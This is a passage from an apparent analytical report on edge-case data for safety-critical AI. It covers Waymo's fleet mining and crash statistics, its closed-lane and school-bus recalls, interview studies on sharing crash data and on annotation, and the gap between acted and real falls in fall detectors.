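Suppose, for example, that 50,000 of 200,000 images contain a pedestrian, 40,000 contain a van and 20 contain geese. With natural logarithms and a negligible α, the pedestrian scores 1.4, the van 1.6 and the geese 9.2. Before the correction, an image of geese on a grass verge would therefore score about three times as high as one of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

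Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum measures how rare a combination would be if its elements occurred independently. It does not account for rare arrangements of common things, which makes it poorly suited to corner cases in the strict sense, such as the van scene. The very rare elements that Mao and colleagues found include geese, police officers and a ship.

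Reviewers manually checked about 2,500 images, the top-ranked 1.25 percent, and kept 1,000. Because they saw only these images, they could remove one of a harmless ship but not recover a dangerous scene ranked below the cutoff.

### Why the yields are not comparable

| | WOD-E2E | nuReasoning | Fidelity Driving Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 6.4 million miles of logs | Over 100,000 clips from filtered logs | About 200,000 scenes from existing datasets |
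| Automatic selection | Rules on tags, plus Gemini | Gemini score of 5 or more | Top 1.25 percent by word rarity |
| Share that reviewers kept | 30 percent | 81.72 percent | About 40 percent |
| Reviewed per item kept | 3.3 miles | 1.2 clips | 2.5 images |

The nearly threefold gap between nuReasoning's and Waymo's figures in the table doesn't establish that nuReasoning's search was more accurate, because Motional's engineers had already removed an unknown amount of ordinary driving before Gemini scored anything. Mao and colleagues also started with datasets that other people had curated. Only Xu and colleagues give the mileage they started from, so only their figures can be converted to a rate per mile driven.

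The reviewers also had different tasks. Waymo's reviewers removed anything that was not a long-tail scenario, and Motional's reviewers confirmed that something had meaningfully changed the car's behaviour. Mao and colleagues wanted the 1,000 most challenging and uncommon scenes, so their reviewers may have rejected images that the other two teams would have kept.

Even with the same logs and the same reviewers, a search with a higher yield can miss more dangerous events. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 such events. A strict search returns 100 clips, of which 90 are dangerous, so its yield is 90 percent and it misses 910 events. A loose search returns 2,000 clips, of which 600 are dangerous, so its yield is 30 percent but it misses only 400. For safety work, the loose search is usually worth the extra reviewing. None of the three papers reports how many events its search missed. Estimating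 that number requires labelling a sample of the discarded recordings.

To compare datasets, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes in several test sets from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored well above the others, with an average of about 93 for its top tenth. This supports their claim that WOD-E2E contains more unusual scenes than its rivals, but the scores are one model's estimates of how unusual a scene looks, and Gemini had also helped select some of the clips.

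### What 271 million miles can measure

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data. The total at the end of March was about 220.6 million, according to the city figures Waymo published then, so the fleet covered about 51 million miles in three months. At that pace, it drives the distance of the WOD-E2E case study every 11 or 12 days. Passengers' fares cover at least part of the cost of the driving, so reviewers' time is a more serious constraint.

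Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 841 (82 percent) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports reductions of 93 percent for crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists.

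The company produced these numbers itself, but outside work points the same way. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. CarScoops adds that people fail to report about a third of injury crashes, whereas robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. The true gap would therefore be wider, unless the human figures already correct for underreporting.

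Which harms the mileage can measure depends on how many of each were recorded. If the 841 fewer crashes are 82 percent of the human figure, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185. That count has a margin of error of roughly 15 percent, so the rate of injury crashes is now well established for this fleet on these roads.

The reduction in serious-injury crashes is less certain. The March figures show 94 percent fewer, a difference of 47 crashes, which implies about 50 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. With only three events, the long-run reduction could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent. The fleet is almost certainly much safer than human drivers on this measure, but three crashes are too few to show whether this year's software is better than last year's.

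Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to support firm conclusions about deaths. At the American rate for 2023, that distance would lead to about 3.4 deaths. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would only just show that Waymo's rate was no higher than the national one. The national rate is also a poor comparison, since analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In addition, the miles come from many versions of the software.

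Like a detector's average score, the crash rates also reveal little about any one rare kind of danger.

### Closed lanes and police hand signals

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its entire fleet twice on the same day, once for driving into closed freeway lanes and once for mishandling intersections where a person directs traffic. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

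*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes an earlier recall of 3,871 vehicles over the freeway problem. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The filing attributes this behaviour to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

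Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Every affected vehicle had the update by 29 June. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department called the freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

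None of those eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they do not appear in the crash statistics. But they are weak evidence of safety. If they were independent, eleven intrusions without a collision would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 24 percent of such intrusions cause a collision. The three on 9 November may not have been independent of one another.

The incidents are rare relative to the fleet's total driving. At the pace of spring 2026, Waymo's cars would have covered about 22 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, or one incident per two million miles. At that rate, as many miles as the WOD-E2E case study searched would contain about three incidents. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, since most robotaxi trips use ordinary streets at least in part.

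The recall over traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions and that the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

Police can also close a road without signs. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a rolling roadblock, in which California patrol cars hold traffic back by weaving slowly across all lanes with their lights on. A Waymo tried to pass one. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car when he first encountered one.

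Waymo knew of these situations. The mining rules that Xu and colleagues published in 2025 include road closures from construction, uniformed people directing traffic, and flooded roads, which were the subject of another recall in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April an empty Waymo car came upon a flooded stretch it could not cross, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit.

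The recalls therefore give some support to Koopman's warning that finding a kind of edge case does not guarantee a fix. So does the fact that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update. Each category contains many variants. For example, an officer may stay visible throughout an instruction or disappear from view in the middle of it. But the published rules don't show how many examples of each variant Waymo had or whether it trained on them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the search, the training or something else fell short.

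### What a search cannot find

A search finds only events that its rules or model can recognise. It can miss events even in a category on its list, as the closed lanes illustrate. If the car drove into a construction zone because its software failed to recognise it, and the search relies on tags from similar software, the recording may never be tagged as construction. Such a search is most likely to miss recordings of the software's own failures, which the developer needs most.

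Developers can use information from outside the car to find rare events in fleet recordings. For example, they could compare the fleet's routes with road authorities' lists of planned closures and pull every recording from a place and time at which a lane was shut. They can use police reports, complaints and calls to remote operators in the same way. These methods can find events the car didn't recognise, but only if somebody noticed or scheduled them.

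Repeated incidents also yield less variety than the same number of unrelated ones. The thirteen intrusions of April and May happened on three days. If several cars drove through the same gap in the same row of cones, their recordings are nearly identical, and splitting them between the training and test sets would be as misleading as splitting neighbouring video frames.

Accidents are even scarcer in a careful fleet's logs. About 185 injury crashes in 271 million miles is one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, the 6.4 million miles in the WOD-E2E case study would contain about four, probably none of them serious. Waymo has recordings of successful responses. In one that CarScoops describes, which closely resembles the van scene, a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car and the robotaxi stops in time. Such clips are useful for training and for checking that new software still brakes,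 but they contain little about cases where a car fails to avoid a pedestrian, such as when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

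## Interviews with practitioners: why crash data are costly and kept private

A recording of the Santa Monica collision could help every company whose cars drive past schools, but companies rarely share such recordings. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who work with records of crashes and near-crashes, each at a different organisation, for *My Precious Crash Data*. Half of the interviewees worked in the conventional car industry and half in specialised automated driving. The researchers found them through their own professional networks because open recruitment was difficult when companies guard their intellectual property.

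The video interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. The researchers asked participants how they managed such data, what they thought of sharing it and how they would prefer to work. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. They concluded that the main obstacle to sharing is a lack of incentive, and that companies could overcome the technical and privacy problems if they wanted to.

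### The work behind a usable case

Raw recordings aren't labelled to show when something critical happened. One data scientist explained that anyone studying failed takeovers, in which a driver doesn't take back control properly, first has to define such a failure and then label the examples. To collect candidates, companies change the settings on their cars remotely, for instance to record vehicles overtaking in tunnels, and wait for it to happen. They also gather bug reports, cases in which the automation switched off, and safety drivers' notes, such as "uncomfortable side swerve", and some companies stage accidents.

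Searching these recordings takes expertise too. An engineer said that a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist usually leaves the rider on the ground, so his team looks for a person lying in the road. An infrastructure manager had no easy way to find the twenty scenarios in which a vehicle performed worst, partly because the data come in many formats.

An engineering manager said she went through every image on which a model had failed and worked out why. She then added more images of the situations that had caused the failures to the training set. After retraining, she repeated the process if the model still failed. Her company had at first outsourced its labelling but later built its own annotation department of 600 to 700 people, all in the United States. Even at an assumed $50,000 each, their wages would come to at least $30 million a year. This is only one company, and the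 interview doesn't show how much of the department's time went on edge cases.

### Why companies keep the results

The finished dataset contains much of what a company has learned. The choice of clips shows which situations the company considers dangerous, and the images collected to correct a model show where that model fails. Interviewees also feared that a competitor could work out their sensor designs or learn about prototypes that never reached production. Some recordings raise questions of liability. A research engineer said that many rare events involve illegal behaviour by drivers, who might refuse to be recorded if companies published the recordings.

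Sandhaus and colleagues add that sharing data is politically fraught even within a company. This claim has less support, because the interviewees they quote talk almost entirely about sharing with outsiders.

The second main finding is that staff regard safety knowledge as a competitive asset. "The data is the new gold," one head of research said, because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market. Another interviewee said every company hopes to have the only dataset with all the secrets. Yet all the interviewees saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that cars from many companies record the same Bay Area streets over and over. None of the twelve used safety-critical data from outside their company to design cars.

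The interviewees played down privacy as an obstacle because companies already blur faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be an excuse. But they interviewed mostly engineers and researchers, not the lawyers and executives who would normally approve a release, so their account of companies' motives is second-hand. The secrecy is also not total, because Waymo has since published WOD-E2E. However, its reviewers marked moments when the car was already responding, so the dataset is not a collection of the missed detections that interviewees were most anxious to hide.

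Some of the worst crashes leave no recording to share. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. One of them, who manages a fleet-analytics product, said that severe impacts destroy the recording hardware in the car, so a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10 percent that include 95 percent of the fatal ones. On those figures, an unrecorded crash is about 170 times as likely to be fatal as a recorded one. The figures come from one person, but if recorders fail in severe impacts, the recorded crashes will be milder on average than crashes as a whole.

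### What regulators receive

American companies do have to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, covers automated driving systems and driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had one of these consequences:

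- **Within five days:** a death, a hospital visit, an inflated air bag or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a towed vehicle also counts.
- **By the middle of the following month, for automated driving systems only:** property damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved.

Companies used to have one day to report serious crashes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported. That should reduce duplicates, which NHTSA lists as one reason its charts can overstate the number of crashes. Advisers to the incoming president had reportedly wanted to abolish the reporting scheme. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in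 Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) welcomed its survival but objected that the changes do little about underreporting.

These reports seldom contain enough to rebuild a test case. To recreate the van scene, a tester would need the positions of the car, the van and the pedestrian from moment to moment, the lighting and preferably the sensor recordings. The American form includes the severity of injuries, the damage, the car's movement before the crash and a written narrative. Companies don't have to attach recordings, and they may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. Any mention of the van would most likely be in the narrative. Even if the company publishes it, a sentence saying that a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van doesn't give her distance or speed, so researchers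 who turn such accounts into simulations have to supply the missing details themselves.

The order also covers only crashes, so NHTSA would not have learned of Waymo's closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 through the order alone.

European rules require event data recorders, often called black boxes, in vehicles with higher levels of automation. Sandhaus and colleagues report that these recorders don't capture detailed information on the location, trajectory, time or context of an event. For example, a recorder might show that the car braked, but not that a van hid the pedestrian. Sandhaus and colleagues also report that outsiders will need a court order to see the data.

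### Vague requirements and hurried labels

Companies also struggle with the data they already own, because someone must specify which cases a dataset needs. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about this for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked for companies in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industry experience. The researchers discussed the emerging themes with a group of thirteen colleagues, three of whom were also interviewees, and identified 17 difficulties.

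Six interviewees said they had no requirements for how varied or complete the training data should be. One had been told to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Five got little help from the safety standards their companies used. One of them explained that ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, gives guidance on acceptable fault rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software.

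The interviewees had similar trouble with run-time monitors, which check a model while it operates. Five couldn't settle on what a monitor should measure, partly because it is unclear how a model's confidence relates to its correctness. A monitor could also select new training examples on the road, but only if its designers knew what kind of variety they were looking for. Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs. One of them blamed a supplier that wouldn't disclose the details, so companies building the same car also keep information from each other.

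The requirements for labels are also unclear. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe. Interviewees mentioned gaps in edge-case coverage in 16 of the 19 interviews. One data scientist said that a guideline can't be concise and also cover every detail. Annotators were unsure, for example, whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Another interviewee complained that labelling tools have no presets for partly hidden pedestrians at night, a situation almost identical to the van scene.

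Tight budgets and deadlines make this worse. A quality expert described cutting manual checks from 10 percent to 5 percent, and others said that annotators skip edge cases to meet quotas. The data scientist estimated that correcting errors caused by tight budgets costs three times as much as labelling properly the first time. At that rate, correcting a tenth of the labels would cancel out a 30 percent saving on labelling. This is only one person's estimate, though, and it leaves out errors that nobody finds.

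The same team's *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) sorts annotation errors into 18 types, including omitted edge cases, and traces some of them to instructions as long as 140 pages. It lists the same participants as the other paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. The researchers dropped any error that came up three times or fewer, which kept the list manageable but could have excluded rare, dangerous errors.

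Gopinath and colleagues describe how one engineer's team tries to check labels without reading them all. The team trains a model on the labels, runs it over all the data and re-examines the recordings where the model's output differs most from the label. This finds many mistakes, but the model may have learned some mistakes from the labels, and it will miss those. None of these interview studies measured how many labels were wrong.

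### What a dozen interviews can establish

| Study | People interviewed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sandhaus and colleagues | 12 | Sharing crash data |
| Heyn and colleagues | 10 | Specifying training data and monitors |
| Saeeda and colleagues (two papers) | 20 | Annotation for automated driving |
| Gopinath and colleagues | 16 | Data quality, mostly in safety-critical systems |

Samples of this size are normal in the field. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of annotation in general, draws on ten interviews. Such samples are useful for showing that something happens and why. One credible account of a team halving its manual checks shows that such cuts occur, and the engineering manager's description of her work explains why a company would regard the resulting images as its own.

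These interviews can't show how common any practice is. None of the twelve people in the crash-data study used outside safety-critical data for design. Even if they had been a random sample, this result would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 22 percent of such staff do. The sample wasn't random, and Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that their own networks led them to people unusually willing to talk. The industry may therefore be more secretive than the interviews suggest. All twelve also spoke from a Western point of view.

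The other studies in the table all have authors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Since the interviewees are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether the studies drew on some of the same companies or even the same people.

### Proposals for sharing

*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a survey of research on edge cases, calls for datasets shared across the community and reports growing recognition that they would improve safety. The twelve interviewees recognised this too, but their companies still kept their data private. Sandhaus and colleagues therefore propose ways to change what a company gains or loses by sharing. The interviews suggest what companies would object to in each proposal.

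Companies could contribute dangerous situations to a shared simulator while keeping their recordings and models private. For the van scene, a company would supply the road layout and everyone's movements. This protects its sensor design but still reveals which situations it has identified as dangerous, and many interviewees considered identifying those situations harder than solving them. Sandhaus and colleagues reply that companies have an interest in shaping the tests used to judge them. That interest could also lead a company to contribute mainly situations that its own cars handle well.

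Universities could act as intermediaries and receive limited data from companies for a particular purpose. Several interviewees liked this idea because it would improve their company's reputation without exposing much to competitors. But Sandhaus and colleagues also want universities to refuse any agreement that doesn't let them publish adequate datasets, which would make the arrangement much less attractive to companies.

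A legal mandate to share would apply to every competitor at once, so no company would lose its lead by sharing first. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest requiring companies to share knowledge essential to safety while letting them keep design secrets. Interviewees said that the same recordings contain both, so companies would probably contest which parts they must share. They would also worry about liability.

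Public money could help pay for curation, including the wages of a large annotation department, but a company that expects its data to bring it to market first would also want compensation for giving up that advantage. Sandhaus and colleagues don't suggest an amount.

One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, in which several organisations train a common model on their own data without sharing it. This could help organisations benefit from each other's data on rare crashes, but it wouldn't give an independent tester any recordings or labels to inspect.

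Aviation is the usual precedent for sharing safety data. Sandhaus and colleagues credit it with non-punitive reporting systems that have standard formats and clear governance, and with flight-data monitoring that lets competitors learn from one another. In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and cannot discipline the people who report.

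The comparison with airlines fails in several places. Airlines mostly buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, whereas driverless-car companies compete on the driving software itself, so a failure report reveals more about the product they are selling. A pilot can learn from a colleague's written account, but a perception model needs labelled sensor data, and recordings from one company's sensors may not suit another's model. Confidential reporting also depends on someone knowing that something went wrong. If a driverless car narrowly misses a pedestrian it never detected, there may be nobody on board to report it.

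## Staged hazards, and examples too harmful to make or keep

A developer that has no recording of a dangerous event, and can't borrow one from a competitor, can stage the event. For example, an actor can fall onto a mat, a dummy can slide out from behind a parked van, or a school bus can put out its stop arm in an empty lot. The organisers know what happened, so they can supply much of the label themselves. But they have to leave out part of what makes the real event dangerous, and the system under test may respond differently without it.

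Collecting dangerous examples can also harm people at the scene during recording, annotators who have to view the material, and the public if harmful material spreads with the dataset. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter, and that one of them suffered recurring visions. Later in 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion images that developers used to train image generators. These risks need different safeguards. Using dummies in place of pedestrians protects people during recording, and counselling can help annotators, but neither prevents a harmful dataset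 from spreading online.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta was filmed going around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin to review its own footage. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, as saying that bus drivers had reported nothing about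 Waymo. The video, however, showed a series of violations, 19 of them by 20 November, according to Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The cameras work much like Waymo's and Motional's searches of fleet data. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software flags possible violations, the camera company's staff discard the doubtful ones and the district's police decide on the rest. Unlike those searches, the cameras don't depend on the car's own view of events, so they also catch a car that drives smoothly past a bus.

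Waymo's own monitoring picked up an incident on 22 September that the company later identified as the first known case of the fault, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

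Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. When it filed the recall on 10 December, the 3,067 vehicles covered already had the fix. The district complained of five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said that updates were in place, but some of the cars involved may not yet have received the fix. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

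In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, offered Waymo the use of his buses and parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the session was apparently meant to help the cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. According to FOX 7 Austin, the latest violations, which brought the total to 24, were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

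### The wrong answer on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published preliminary findings on the January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

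Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from elsewhere. A fourth driver went by before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

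The assistant had a labelling task, which was to answer a yes-or-no question from one image source, and a child's safety depended on the answer. The software referred an uncertain case to a person, as many safety designs recommend, and the person answered incorrectly. The preliminary findings don't explain why. They also don't include the number of such questions that assistants answered correctly, so nobody outside the company can work out an error rate.

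More violations followed, including one on 25 March that the NTSB added to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 the board was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA has opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the November fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), replied that it has had no citations since March.

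### Did the staged session fail?

The later violations don't establish that the morning of recording in the parking lot failed to improve the cars' driving, partly because the recordings may not have been used to update the cars by then. In mid-January, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was still reviewing what it had collected, and it has not published what it did with the data afterwards.

The session may also have addressed a different fault from the one in the recall. Waymo described it as a collection of "various light patterns and conditions", which would help a car detect that a bus's signals are on. The recall blames software that classed the car as blocking the bus, and more pictures of flashing lights would not correct that. Recognition probably mattered in January, since the software had to send a query about the signals, but better recognition would have helped only if it had made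 the query unnecessary. Hafezizadeh also says that some cars didn't stop at all before passing, which doesn't fit the recall's explanation, so there may have been more than one fault from the start.

The counts are too small to show much either way. The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks up to 20 November, or 1.5 a week, and five more in the next eight weeks. If two of those eight weeks were school holidays, the earlier rate would have produced about nine violations. Even with no change in the rate, chance would produce five or fewer about one time in nine. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" is therefore plausible but unproven. Any improvement could be due to the November software as easily as to the session.

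NHTSA found that most incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate could have fallen considerably. The faulty release was widespread for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period after the fix was twice as long even if every later incident happened by the end of March. Still, a fix for a known fault should have brought the number of incidents close to zero, and it didn't. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so no one else can calculate the rate.

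"The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told The Texas Tribune, contrasting the cars with human drivers. The district has issued more than 7,000 tickets, and about 98 percent of the drivers who received one in the first semester did not receive another. This is weak evidence that people learn, because if 7,000 tickets fell at random on half a million drivers, more than 99 percent of those ticketed would get only one. His complaint is stronger when applied to fleets, because one company controls all the cars and can correct them all at once.

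Waymo could answer this question by training two versions of its software, one with the staged recordings and one without, and running both on recordings of real bus encounters held out of training. Until somebody does this, the Austin case mainly shows that a test needs to reproduce the whole chain of events. The lot had two test cars and seven buses, but probably no children and no line of impatient drivers going around the bus, and the staging may not have involved a remote assistant either.

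### Acted falls and real falls

Researchers have made the missing comparison for fall detectors, which are worn sensors or cameras that call for help when an older person falls. A missed fall can be deadly. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which half of the older people who had lain on the floor for hours died within six months, even when the fall had not directly injured them.

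Bagalà and colleagues estimate that capturing 100 real falls takes about 100,000 days of wearing a sensor, or 300 person-years. Most developers therefore ask healthy young volunteers to fall onto mats, but the volunteers know the fall is coming, and the mat softens the impact. *Energy-Efficient Fall-Detection System Using LoRa and Hybrid Algorithms*, which itself relies on acted falls, adds that actors following a script don't make the sudden movements people make to save themselves in a real fall.

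In the first systematic test of its kind, Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published detection methods on 29 real falls. The methods caught 57 percent on average, and the best caught 83 percent. On three people's full-day recordings, the methods raised between 3 and 85 false alarms. In their developers' reports, eight of the methods had caught between 76 and 97 percent of acted falls, and another had caught all 240. Acting may not explain the whole gap, because nearly all the real falls came from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that destroys balance, and most of them fell backwards. A detector tuned on healthy actors might also have done badly on acted falls by these patients.

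Video detectors have shown much larger drops in performance. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) trained the same model separately on seven collections of acted falls. They tested each version on acted falls it hadn't seen, then on clips of real accidents.

| Acted falls used for training | Acted falls caught | Real falls caught |
|---|---|---|
| CMDFall | 91.2 percent | 51.1 percent |
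| UP-Fall | 57.9 percent | 9.5 percent |
| Le2i | 100 percent | 56.8 percent |
| GMDCSA24 | 76.5 percent | 37.8 percent |
| EDF | 100 percent | 15.6 percent |
| OCCU | 100 percent | 8.7 percent |
| CaucaFall | 100 percent | 8.0 percent |

Some of the perfect scores are based on very few falls, since CaucaFall has only 100 videos. The real clips have moving cameras, clutter and outdoor scenes, whereas the volunteers acted their falls in laboratories and apartments in front of fixed cameras. The table therefore shows the effect of the whole staged setting, which a buyer of such a detector would want to know, but it can't isolate the effect of acting.

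More footage from the same setting seems to help little. Le2i contains less than an hour of video, filmed in four environments, but a model trained on it detected real falls slightly better than one trained on about 50 hours from CMDFall. The Le2i model scored 58.8 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed falls and false alarms, and the CMDFall model scored 52.3. Schneider and colleagues also merged eight collections, and training on the merged set gave a score of 61.2.

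The models did even worse at recognising someone who has already fallen and is still on the floor, which matters most for getting help. The model trained on Le2i scored 97.7 on acted examples and 33.1 on real ones. Schneider and colleagues point out that actors get up straight away, so the recordings contain little of the aftermath. This omission was unintentional, since the script ended with the fall. A developer who stages a near miss with a car could make the same mistake.

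Recent work with worn sensors is more encouraging. *The Impact of the Accelerometer Sampling Rate* trained a neural network on acted falls. In tests, the network caught 87 of 90 acted falls, 18 of 22 real falls by older adults, and 48 of 49 real falls by people with multiple sclerosis. *A Feature Engineering Method for Smartphone-Based Fall Detection* lists other models trained on acted falls that caught about 87 to 93 percent of real falls from the same collection of older adults' recordings.

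The detector caught 82 percent of the falls, but with only 22 falls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 95 percent. Worse, the recordings had no timestamps, so the researchers labelled the largest jolt in each one as the fall. If the real fall was a gentle slide to the floor and the largest jolt was something else, the label is wrong, and a detector that responds to large jolts would still be scored as correct. The researchers also set the alarm threshold at 0.4 for one collection and 0.85 for the other. If they chose these thresholds after seeing the data, the scores are too high. When one person wore the device for a week without falling, it raised 58 false alarms, about eight a day.

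Even so, the gap for worn sensors now looks much smaller than for video. A likely reason is that a waist sensor records movement and impact, which an actor can partly reproduce, but not the room, lighting or camera angle. The choice of acted falls also matters. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017) modelled its acted falls on the most common circumstances of real falls among older adults. Its detector caught eight of ten real falls, a promising result from a very small sample.

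Neither of two recent reviews suggests that the wider field has caught up. *Real-Time Vision-Based Fall Detection Systems for the Elderly* found that none of the video datasets it could verify included older adults. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* reports consistently higher performance in simulated conditions than in real dementia care, although it compares different systems doing different tasks. Recordings of real falls are available, however. Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, analysed 143 real falls, the largest collection at the time. It would be sensible to train on acted falls, which are easy to collect, and keep the real ones for testing.

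### Planned encounters in the air and on the track

The shortage is worse in aviation, because a drone that has to avoid other aircraft can't learn from collisions. In 2021, Amazon's drone-delivery division released the Airborne Object Tracking dataset, a large staged collection of 4,943 recordings of about two minutes each, or roughly 165 hours. Many show planned encounters in which another aircraft flew near the camera on an agreed path.

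Planning the encounter solves part of the labelling problem. A distant aircraft may fill only a few pixels, and an annotator can't judge its distance from the picture. When both aircraft log their positions by satellite navigation, software can calculate the distance between them at every moment. The dataset has no such measurement for aircraft that happened to pass by. Planned flights still stop short of the worst case, because no responsible pilot holds a collision course to the end. They can test whether a system detects an approaching aircraft in time, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can escape at the last second.

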